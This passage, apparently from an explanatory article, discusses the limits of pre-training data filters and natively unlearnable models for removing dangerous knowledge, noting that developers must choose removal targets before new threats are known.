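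A harder problem is that the developer has to decide what to remove before anyone knows what attackers will want. A filter for biology does nothing about a danger in chemistry discovered a year later. Natively unlearnable models are more flexible, because the developer can choose which source to remove after training, but only from the sources defined at the start. Ghosal and colleagues say removal requests that don't match those sources remain an open problem. If the original plan doesn't cover a new threat, the developer has to train again, distil the model, or go back to pruning and unlearning the finished one.
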